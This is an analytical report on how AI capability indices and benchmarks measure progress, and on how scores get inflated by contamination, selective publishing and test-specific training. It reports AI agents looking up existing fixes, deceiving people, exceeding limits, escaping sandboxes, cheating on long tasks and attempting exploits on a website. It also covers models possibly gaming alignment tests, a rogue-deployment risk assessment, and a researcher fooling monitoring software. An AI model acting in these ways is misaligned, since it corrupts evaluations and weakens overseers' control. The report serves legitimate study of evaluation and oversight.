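METR's original time horizon relied mostly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In their update of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that require judgment than on coding.

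In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

This fits Epoch AI's caution that the speedup may not extend far beyond programming and math. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer immediately, but it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. The ECI also relies mostly on tasks with clear answers, so its 14 points a year is best read as the pace on those tasks. Measuring progress in judgment would require testing several generations of models on the same open-ended tasks, and those tasks are new.

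#### How solid is the time horizon trend?

The human completion times behind the time horizon are rough, because sometimes only a few people tried a task and sometimes none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

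The horizons were much less certain than the trend. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The trend holds because such errors affect all the models similarly. If every horizon is really twice as long, models reached a one-hour horizon sooner, but the doubling time is the same.

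The measured growth in time horizons would be too slow if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers. Those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical person, which would make the recent models' horizons too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

Fithian's finding that AI easily crosses the range below 30 minutes is more directly relevant to the 2024 speedup. In the METR results that Epoch AI used, the longest time horizon rose from 5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes with o1 in December 2024, then to 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Both increases were a little over sevenfold, but the first took 21 months and the second took 11.

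If Fithian is right, the first step was also the easier one, since most of it was below 30 minutes. The speedup in ability would then be larger than the speedup in time horizon. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 alone ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

### How much of the progress comes from better methods?

A developer can improve its models by using more computing power or by using the same amount more efficiently. The second is called algorithmic progress, and researchers usually express it as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability.

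Ho and colleagues estimated it from their capability scores with this formula:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and log is the natural logarithm. The number k describes how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and b covers everything else, including better data and better training methods.

The calculation has three steps:

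1. Estimate k from models that differ in compute but not in method. Three families of Meta's Llama models met this condition, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points.
2. Subtract k log F from the capability of each frontier model to get its b, and measure how fast b rises. The result was 0.297 units a year.
3. Convert the rise in b into compute: e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

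By this estimate, a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year as the year before to reach the same capability. With constant compute, models would still gain about 0.3 units a year, roughly half of the total pace of 0.55.

The uncertainty is enormous. The three Llama families gave quite different values of k, and with them different rates of progress:

| Family | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
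|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

A small k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute contributes less to capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement, so b rises faster. Each unit of b also corresponds to more compute, because the last step divides by k. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to leave it out, so the full range goes from 1, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50.

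For example, in Epoch AI's data up to December 2025, GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8 and an estimated training compute of 2.1 × 10^25 operations. DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months later, has an ECI of 139.3 and used about a fifth of that compute. With the average k, reaching R1's score with GPT-4's methods would have taken about 29 times GPT-4's compute. R1's methods were therefore about 150 times as efficient, a 15-fold improvement each year. The k from Llama 2 gives an 11-fold yearly improvement, and the k from Llama 3.1 gives 31-fold. All three figures are above the central estimate, partly because R1 used unusually little training compute for its score.

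Outsiders also have to guess how much compute went into most leading models. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 ranges from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 operations. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes GPT-5's b by 0.39 units, which is more than a typical year of algorithmic progress.

Finally, the formula assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute in small and large training runs. Some methods may help mainly at large scale, but Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this. The sixfold figure is a reasonable central guess, but it is too uncertain to support conclusions that depend on whether the true figure is, say, four or eight.

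### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open models, which anyone can download, matter for policy because their developers can't withdraw them after release. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

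These estimates can all be right, because the lag depends on what one measures. A simple way to calculate it is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one and count the months between their releases. Epoch AI's 2025 data contain both an ECI and a time horizon for these four open models:

| Open model | Release | Lag on the ECI | Lag on the time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
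| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1 month | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 5 months | 5 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 8 months | 5 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 7 months | 8 months |

Neither measure consistently gives the longer lag. An open model good at short math problems but weak at long software tasks will look closer to the frontier on an index with a lot of math. Similarly, the general ECI includes very little cybersecurity, so a model's weakness there would barely affect its score.

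The estimated lag of open models also depends on when it is measured. When Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025, its ECI of 145.3 put it about three months behind OpenAI's o3. No open model in the data had beaten that score by the start of December, so the best open model was then over seven months behind. The lag shrinks with each strong open release and grows until the next one, so an estimate made just after a release will favor open models.

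At a pace of 14 points a year, one ECI point corresponds to about 26 days of progress. The 90% interval for Qwen3-235B-Thinking extended about 3 points in either direction, or about 11 weeks, which is nearly as large as a three-month lag.

A new version of a fixed-weight index can also change the estimate of how far open models trail closed ones. For example, version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index widened the gap from 3 points to 12. Converting such a gap into months requires older closed models' scores on the new version, which few of them have.

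The cybersecurity estimate is the right one for a government worried about freely available hacking tools. A company choosing a model to run on its own servers would learn more from the general index, or from the part of it closest to the company's work.

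## How can a developer raise its score without a more capable model?

A lead in points or a lag in months shows a difference in ability only if equal scores mean equal ability, whoever trained the model. Scores can fail this condition even if no one lies. A model's training data may include the test questions or very similar ones. The developer may also choose which results to publish, which settings to test with, and which of many trial versions to enter on a leaderboard.

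### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is hard to avoid because developers train on much of the public internet, and benchmarks end up there along with their solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for example, come from bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 public Python projects. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

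OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three recited the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's ID.

Remembering a fix is especially useful on this benchmark because many of its tests are flawed. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so a model that has seen the fix may know a name that a more capable model would have to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained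 in the previous six months. Memory may not explain all 31, but if it explains half, it added about three points to the model's score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured memorization in four Chinese base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained as assistants. The researchers showed each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote the test's next questions in order, with their answers and a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

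The researchers then recalculated the models' averages over 20 benchmarks, counting every answer to a leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points.

This correction is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it has also memorized. The detected leaks added at most 16.6 points to ERNIE's average. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 86% of the GSM8K questions it hadn't recited, compared with 91% on the whole test. It may have seen those questions too, so the real inflation is unknown.

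Signs of memorization have also appeared on Terminal-Bench 4.0, part of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving any vocal ranges. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden grading tests check. It also stated hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, and the older Kimi K3 did so on one. A model could guess some of these rules, since choirs have fairly standard ranges. But K3.1 Pro also kept following a hidden rule after other researchers changed the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a guess.

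### Practicing for the test

A developer can also train a model on thousands of problems that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. Critics call this "benchmaxxing". It is not clearly wrong, because a model that practices fixing bugs may really get better at fixing bugs, but the gain may not carry over to other work.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then gave all the models the same extra training on multiple-choice questions or math problems, and the lead shrank to half a point on both tests. Giving the extra training to only some of the older models created a similar lead.

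Leaked questions were probably not the main cause, because on two other benchmarks the newer models led only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

The ECI includes both MMLU and GSM8K, so practice for these tests probably accounts for part of the early rise in ECI scores. Practice would also affect Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, because they attribute to better methods any gain that extra compute doesn't explain.

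More recent results suggest that the benefits of practice for coding tests can be just as narrow. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) compared seven public models that developers had tuned for SWE-bench with their base models. The tuned models did much better on SWE-bench, but on four other coding tests they did worse in 18 of 28 comparisons and better in 10. If tuning made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that unfavorable about one time in eleven, so the results are stronger evidence that the gains don't transfer than that tuning does harm.

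*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested two models on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and on slightly modified versions of the same tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may have made the tasks harder, which could explain part of the drop.

### Choosing what to publish and how to test

When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted 30 on which Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol, and 12 on which it beat Claude Fable 5. The wins may all be deserved, but Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so the counts are weak evidence of how the models would compare on a list someone else chose.

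Accurate results can mislead if a developer publishes them selectively. Suppose a model's results on 20 benchmarks scatter around its true level with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points. If the developer publishes only the better half, their average will be about 2.3 points too high.

A developer can raise its score on a latent-capability index by publishing only its better benchmark results, because the fit in effect treats missing results as if they would have looked like the others. The ECI is less exposed to this because it uses developers' own scores mainly for old benchmarks, which matter little for new models.

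A developer can also raise its score through elicitation, by leaving the project's history and the internet available to the model during a coding test. Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, used an AI agent to check how models had solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. Its score dropped sharply when the testers blocked the project's history and restricted internet access. A developer that leaves both available may not know that this raised its score.

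Less obvious settings matter too. A reader's comment under *How far behind are open models* compares two sets of results on ARC-AGI-2. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured 63% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's own makers had measured about 69% and 85%. A developer that tries several setups can report the best one. (Under a rule that restricts high-scoring models, it might prefer the worst.)

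### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can raise its score by running the same test with many versions of a model and keeping the best result. This works even if the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. In early 2025, Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to do this in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta tested shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

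The researchers also tried the method by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

The margins of error for the identical copies were about 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. In March 2026, the best models from the top four companies were only slightly further apart than that.

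Private testing also gives a company more of the users' questions, which it can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data helped little on other tasks.

Developers can use the same method in-house on any public benchmark, including those in the ECI.

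### How much of the gain reaches the index?

In a fixed-weight index, a 20-point gain on a benchmark with a weight of 10% raises the total by 2 points. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives that weight to three benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 4.0. When version 5.0 of the index came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by a single point. Inflating the score on one of those benchmarks by 20 points would therefore raise the total by twice that lead.

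In a latent-capability index, the effect depends on the benchmark's slope and noise and on how many other results the model has. If the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes stay fixed, a small rise in one score changes the model's capability by approximately:

change in capability = (f_b × rise / v_b) / Σ(f_k² / v_k)

Here f is how much the expected score rises per ECI point at the model's current level, and v is the square of the benchmark's typical error. b is the inflated benchmark, and the sum covers every benchmark k that has a score for the model.

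Take a model that scores about 50% on every benchmark. All the benchmarks have a slope of 0.2 and are equally noisy, except where the table says otherwise. These are the approximate effects of a 20-point rise:

| What the developer inflates | Benchmarks with a score | Rise in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark | 4 | 1.0 |
| One benchmark | 10 | 0.4 |
| One benchmark | 20 | 0.2 |
| One benchmark with a slope of 0.08 | 10 | 0.2 |
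| One benchmark with twice the typical error | 10 | 0.1 |
| All ten benchmarks | 10 | 4.0 |

In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about 3 points apart. A developer could raise a new model's index score by a third of that gap by inflating one benchmark result if the model had only four, but inflating one of twenty would make little difference.

The last row shows the limit of averaging. Averaging cancels errors that go in different directions, but all these methods push scores up. If a developer trains for only one test in ten, the other nine dilute the gain, but training for the whole family of public tests raises every score. An extra 20 points on each public benchmark in the Artificial Analysis index, which together have 40% of the weight, would raise the total by 8 points.

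Refitting the benchmarks in the ECI can worsen the distortion from inflated scores. If one developer inflates one score, the fit treats it partly as noise because it is inconsistent with the model's other results. But if many developers train for the same benchmark, its estimated difficulty falls, and a model whose developer didn't train for it looks weaker. And if scores on the public tests all rise together, a private test without that rise is treated as noisy and loses influence.

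### Do open-weight models gain more from this?

Epoch AI says there is "some evidence" that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, so the ECI may understate how far behind these models are. Their average lag on the ECI from January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points.

The main evidence comes from comparing public and private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks, each with score thresholds usually 5 points apart, and measures the months between the first closed model to reach each threshold and the first open one. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

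Training for the test may not explain all of that difference. The private set includes all the reasoning benchmarks, and open models may be weaker at reasoning. Testers also tend to run open models through outside hosting companies to avoid sending secret questions to the developer, and the models sometimes perform slightly worse there. A few of the private tests are not fully private. For instance, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath problems, which may have helped its models. All three effects would make open models look worse on private tests, so the extra four months probably overstate the role of benchmark optimization.

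A test of how well models use software tools points the other way. The makers of *MCP-Atlas* (2026) published 500 of its tasks and kept 500 private:

| Models | Public score minus private score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | +8.4 points |
| Google | +5.2 points |
| Anthropic | +4.8 points |
| Open models | +3.8 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.8 points |

The public half may be easier, and the comparison covers few models, so the makers don't treat these gaps as evidence of contamination. But open models have a smaller gap than any of the three companies' models, and one would expect theirs to be the largest if they had been trained harder for public tests.

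Contamination is also easier to detect in open models. The continuation test that found it in ERNIE needs a base model, and the leading closed developers don't release theirs. Even among the four open models tested, two had almost none.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to appear close behind the best closed models. He also calls it naive to attribute their success to overfitting. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Public scores probably overstate the capability of open models somewhat more than that of closed models, but nobody has shown by how much, and the difference clearly varies by developer.

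### What do the defenses cost?

#### Independent runs

If an outside tester runs all the models, developers can't leave out bad results or pick the most flattering setup. This is still far from standard. A single independent tester had run every model under comparable conditions on only six of the 17 benchmarks in *How far behind are open models*.

Independent runs cost money, but they can stay largely open because the tester can publish the method and the results. They come too late to stop contamination or practice, which happen during training. They also replace the developer's elicitation with the tester's, which may be worse. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its setup for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. After such an upgrade, a model may score higher only because it has better tools.

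#### Private tests

Private tests are the best protection against contamination, but the public can't check them. OpenAI's engineers could find the flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified because they had access to the tasks and the grading code. If a private test has similar flaws, outsiders must rely on its owner to find them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that a change in score is hard to explain without seeing the tasks, and that developers can still test repeatedly in private and disclose only the good results.

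A private test also becomes less secret with use, because testing a closed model means sending the questions to the developer's servers. Developers can still practice on similar tasks, especially if the test's owner publishes samples so that they know what to expect. The same can happen with the secret tests that developers write for themselves.

One compromise is to publish half the tasks, as in MCP-Atlas, and report a score for each half. The public can inspect the published half, and an unusually large gap between the two scores is a reason to look closer. Another compromise is to publish all the questions after the results are in. The public can then inspect the whole test, but the tester has to write a new one for the next round.

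#### New benchmarks

An index can replace a compromised benchmark and stay just as open if the new one is public. However, the switch breaks the index's record over time, and the new benchmark may soon prove flawed as well. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. Later that year, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

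New tasks can keep models from relying on previously published solutions, but they don't stop developers from practicing for a benchmark once it is popular. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's makers wrote 113 new tasks and never submitted the solutions to the public projects involved. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, a DeepLearning.AI article, described such tasks as unlikely to be in models' training data. By November, however, two models were losing 13 and 16 points when researchers made small changes to DeepSWE's tasks.

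#### Publishing every result

Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would make testing more open, but it would also reveal developers' unreleased and failed models. A company could avoid this by moving more of its testing in-house, where the rule doesn't apply.

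The rule also wouldn't reveal contamination. For that, developers would have to report how much of each benchmark appears in their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that they should, and note that most models have no such public figures. Developers can search their training data for copied questions without publishing it, but the public would then have to trust their count unless an auditor got access to the data.

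## What does a public index leave out of sight?

Anyone can recompute the ECI, but it covers only models that outsiders can test. In June 2026, Anthropic had two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It released only Fable 5 to the public, so independent testers couldn't evaluate Mythos 5, as DeepLearning.AI pointed out in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

Access can also end without warning. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic suspended access to both models after a US government directive. Fable 5 ranked first on the ECI at the time, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. A suspended model can keep its place in a ranking, but nobody can test it on a new benchmark.

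### Models in use before their release

Companies use new models internally before they sell them. At a pace of 14 ECI points a year, a company that uses a model for three months before releasing it is about 3.5 points ahead of its own public score. Outsiders usually don't know how long a model was used internally before its release.

The same model may also do more for its developer than for a customer, because the developer can run it with far more computing power. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at about 10,000 times, though this is his impression and not a measurement.

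According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

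No ranking of released models could support either conclusion. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety tests that outsiders run just before release. Its example is the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

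### Scores are least precise at the top

ECI scores are least certain for the strongest models, even when everyone can test them. A benchmark score near 0% or 100% is compatible with a wide range of capabilities. With a slope of 0.2 and a noise level of 0.1, an ECI estimate from one benchmark score has a typical error of about 2 points if the score is 50%, about 3.3 points if it is 90%, and about 7 points if it is 98%. About 13 scores of 98% provide as much information as one score of 50%.

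Many of the leading models' scores are uninformative because these models have nearly solved the old benchmarks and may score close to zero on the newest. There has also been less time to test them. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the 90% interval widened from 2.8 points for o1 to 3.8 for Gemini 3 Pro, 5.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 6.5 for Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5's interval corresponds to more than five months of progress at the recent pace. The intervals have widened partly because newer models are farther from the anchors. But a policymaker who wants to know whether the newest model has passed a certain level still faces all of this uncertainty.

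The intervals tend to narrow over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, gave Gemini 3 Pro an interval almost 7 points wide. By September 2026, that interval had shrunk by almost half.

An early score can also move a lot. In spring 2026, Tech Jack Solutions reported an ECI of 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro, with a 90% interval of 155 to 161, and noted that the top four models were within three points of each other. By September the estimate was 161.7, just above that interval. The change shows that a three-point lead means little in the weeks after a release, when most people read about it. One such case doesn't show that the intervals are too narrow, because a 90% interval should miss occasionally.

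### A specific danger: cybersecurity

The general ECI contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so a model could become much better at breaking into computer systems with little effect on its score, unless it also got better at the programming tasks the index includes.

Epoch AI partly fills this gap with its separate Cyber ECI. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a Cyber ECI but no general one, so it doesn't appear in the general ranking.

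Adding the Cyber ECI's 34 extra tests to the general index would make more than a third of the collection about cybersecurity, and the index would no longer be very general. Separate scores are the better solution, but someone has to build one for each danger, and Epoch AI's documentation describes none for biology.

A cyber score is also only part of what a government needs to know. Two models that are equally good at hacking pose different risks if one refuses to help attackers and anyone can download and modify the other.

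### Ability, behavior and safeguards

Safeguards can lower a capability score. When an Anthropic filter flagged a request sent to Fable 5 through the API that most testers use, the model refused to answer. Testers could count the task as a failure or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the fallback to Opus 4.8 happened on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

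Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a score of 53% for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, where a filter caused refusals and fallbacks on 9% of the tasks. If none of those tasks counted as correct and Fable 5 could have solved them all, it would have scored 62% without the filter. The true figure is probably lower, but nobody can calculate it from the published total.

Whether a score should count refusals depends on the question it is used to answer. Customers get the model with its filters, so a score meant for them should include refusals. A score without refusals is better for judging what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

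Bad behavior can raise a capability score. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to. Some broke out of the closed environments they were supposed to work in. METR also found cheating in some apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. A benchmark that checks only the final result would count those runs as successes. Outside artificial scenarios, however, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

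Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI agents attempted exploits on Epoch's website in October 2026, during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs. The ECI has no input that would lower a model's score for attempting such exploits.

### Does a general score say anything about safety?

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested how far safety benchmarks measure something separate from capability. It reduced models' results on ordinary benchmarks to a single capabilities score, much like the main component in Burnham's analysis, and then checked how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

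About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present the higher scores as progress on safety, which is what the researchers mean by "safetywashing". The pattern varied by topic:

| Relationship with general capability | Topics |
|---|---|
| Strong: more capable models scored as safer | Alignment, truthfulness, oversight of stronger models, resistance to fixed sets of attacks |
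| Weak | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) |
| Negative: more capable models scored as less safe | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), knowledge useful for weapons |

A benchmark that correlates strongly with a capability index still has some value. A model with more factual knowledge will make fewer false statements, which benefits users. But the benchmark adds little to the index, and it can't show whether a model will make false statements even when it has the correct information.

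Some of the same researchers addressed that question in 2025 with a benchmark called MASK. A model first answers a neutrally worded question, which is meant to show what the model believes, and then answers under pressure to lie. The benchmark checks whether the answer changes. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

By 2026, researchers had another reason to distrust safety benchmarks, since models might be gaming them. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests. Apollo Research also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, among the limits of testing finished models. METR put little weight on benchmarks of models' tendencies in its risk report.

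A capability score still has one use for safety, because a model's intentions hardly matter if it is too weak to do something dangerous. METR used this reasoning to conclude that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment, but it relied on specific evidence, including open-ended challenges such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. It found that agents were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and anticipating an opponent than at engineering, a difference that a general average would hide. An average can suggest which models need a closer look, but a high score is not evidence that a model is safe.

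### Who pays for the measurements?

Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI, but the public code and data protect well against a biased calculation. They protect less well against a biased choice of benchmarks, because a list that favored one company would give everyone who ran the code the same result. Critics can remove benchmarks and repeat the fit, but they can't easily add tests that nobody has run.

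Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria leave room for judgment, but critics can check its selection against them.

OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI created, caused more controversy. Epoch AI disclosed the funding in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI later said it should have been more open with them. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Epoch AI, the company had agreed not to train on them, and Epoch AI kept a separate set of problems for checking.

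Special access to FrontierMath probably has only a small direct effect on a model's ECI. FrontierMath supplies two of the index's benchmarks. If a model had scores on 20 similar benchmarks and special access raised both FrontierMath scores by 20 percentage points, its ECI would rise by about 0.4 points. The damage to trust may be larger, since outsiders can't inspect most of the problems and have to rely on Epoch AI.

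Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions and private benchmarking, and its customers include AI companies. Its founders have said that nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings, and that the firm sometimes tests models through accounts developers can't identify, to make sure it gets the same service as everyone else. It also depends on developers' goodwill for early access, as when it tested Fable 5 before the launch. Selling services to the companies it ranks gives the firm a conflict of interest, which publishing its methods can reduce but not eliminate. None of this shows that its rankings are biased.

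METR has stricter rules about money. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it does use a significant amount of free computing credit from developers. It depends on them more for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on a report that Anthropic wrote. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

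METR got much deeper access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the study, examined data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

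An index built from public tests doesn't require the developer's permission. Epoch AI can publish a score that a developer dislikes, but it can't see what the model is doing inside the company.

### What only developers can disclose

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, also finds existing benchmarks insufficient for this. It adds that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

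In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements to fill this gap and published figures for itself.

#### How much research does AI lead?

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the concern as a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that makes the more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research.

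An index can't show this shift, because two companies could use equally capable models and give them very different responsibilities. But the figure is less certain than its precision suggests, because Anthropic based it on ratings by its own models and the result depends on how those ratings distinguish helping from leading. The rise since February is more informative than the level, provided the raters and definitions stayed the same. Companies would all have to use the same raters and definitions for their figures to be comparable.

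#### Can people oversee the agents?

The second measurement concerns how well Anthropic can monitor its AI agents and intervene in what they do. A capable agent that people can quickly stop is less dangerous than the same agent without supervision, but both would have the same ECI.

Outsiders have tested such oversight directly. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and trying to get around the monitoring software, and disabled or fooled it with modest effort. METR still thought that current models would find this very hard, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and planning would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR's *Updates* lists a similar three-week test at OpenAI in October 2026, which also uncovered new vulnerabilities.

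Regular figures on oversight could show whether such weaknesses are getting better or worse. They would be more convincing alongside tests like these, since a company can't count misbehavior its monitors miss.

#### Where does the computing power go?

Computing power is one of the easiest inputs to verify, according to Anthropic, and its allocation shows what a company is working on. It also helps explain why progress speeds up, which a rising index can't do.

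METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50%, using a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective research labor, progress becomes about 46% faster when computing power for experiments stays the same, and twice as fast when that computing power also doubles. Tadepalli argues that research labor and computing power tend to rise together, because a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more computing power.

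Benchmark scores alone can't show how much of a speedup in AI progress comes from research compute and how much comes from other causes. This matters for policy because limits on research compute would slow progress more if compute is responsible for much of the speedup.

Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and check these figures, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Until they do, the public mostly has to trust the company's figures.

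### METR's proposal on loss of control

None of Anthropic's three measurements estimates how likely people are to lose control of an AI system. That risk concerns what AI systems might do against people's wishes and whether anyone could stop them, which an index doesn't measure. METR addresses it in a separate proposal for keeping the public better informed.

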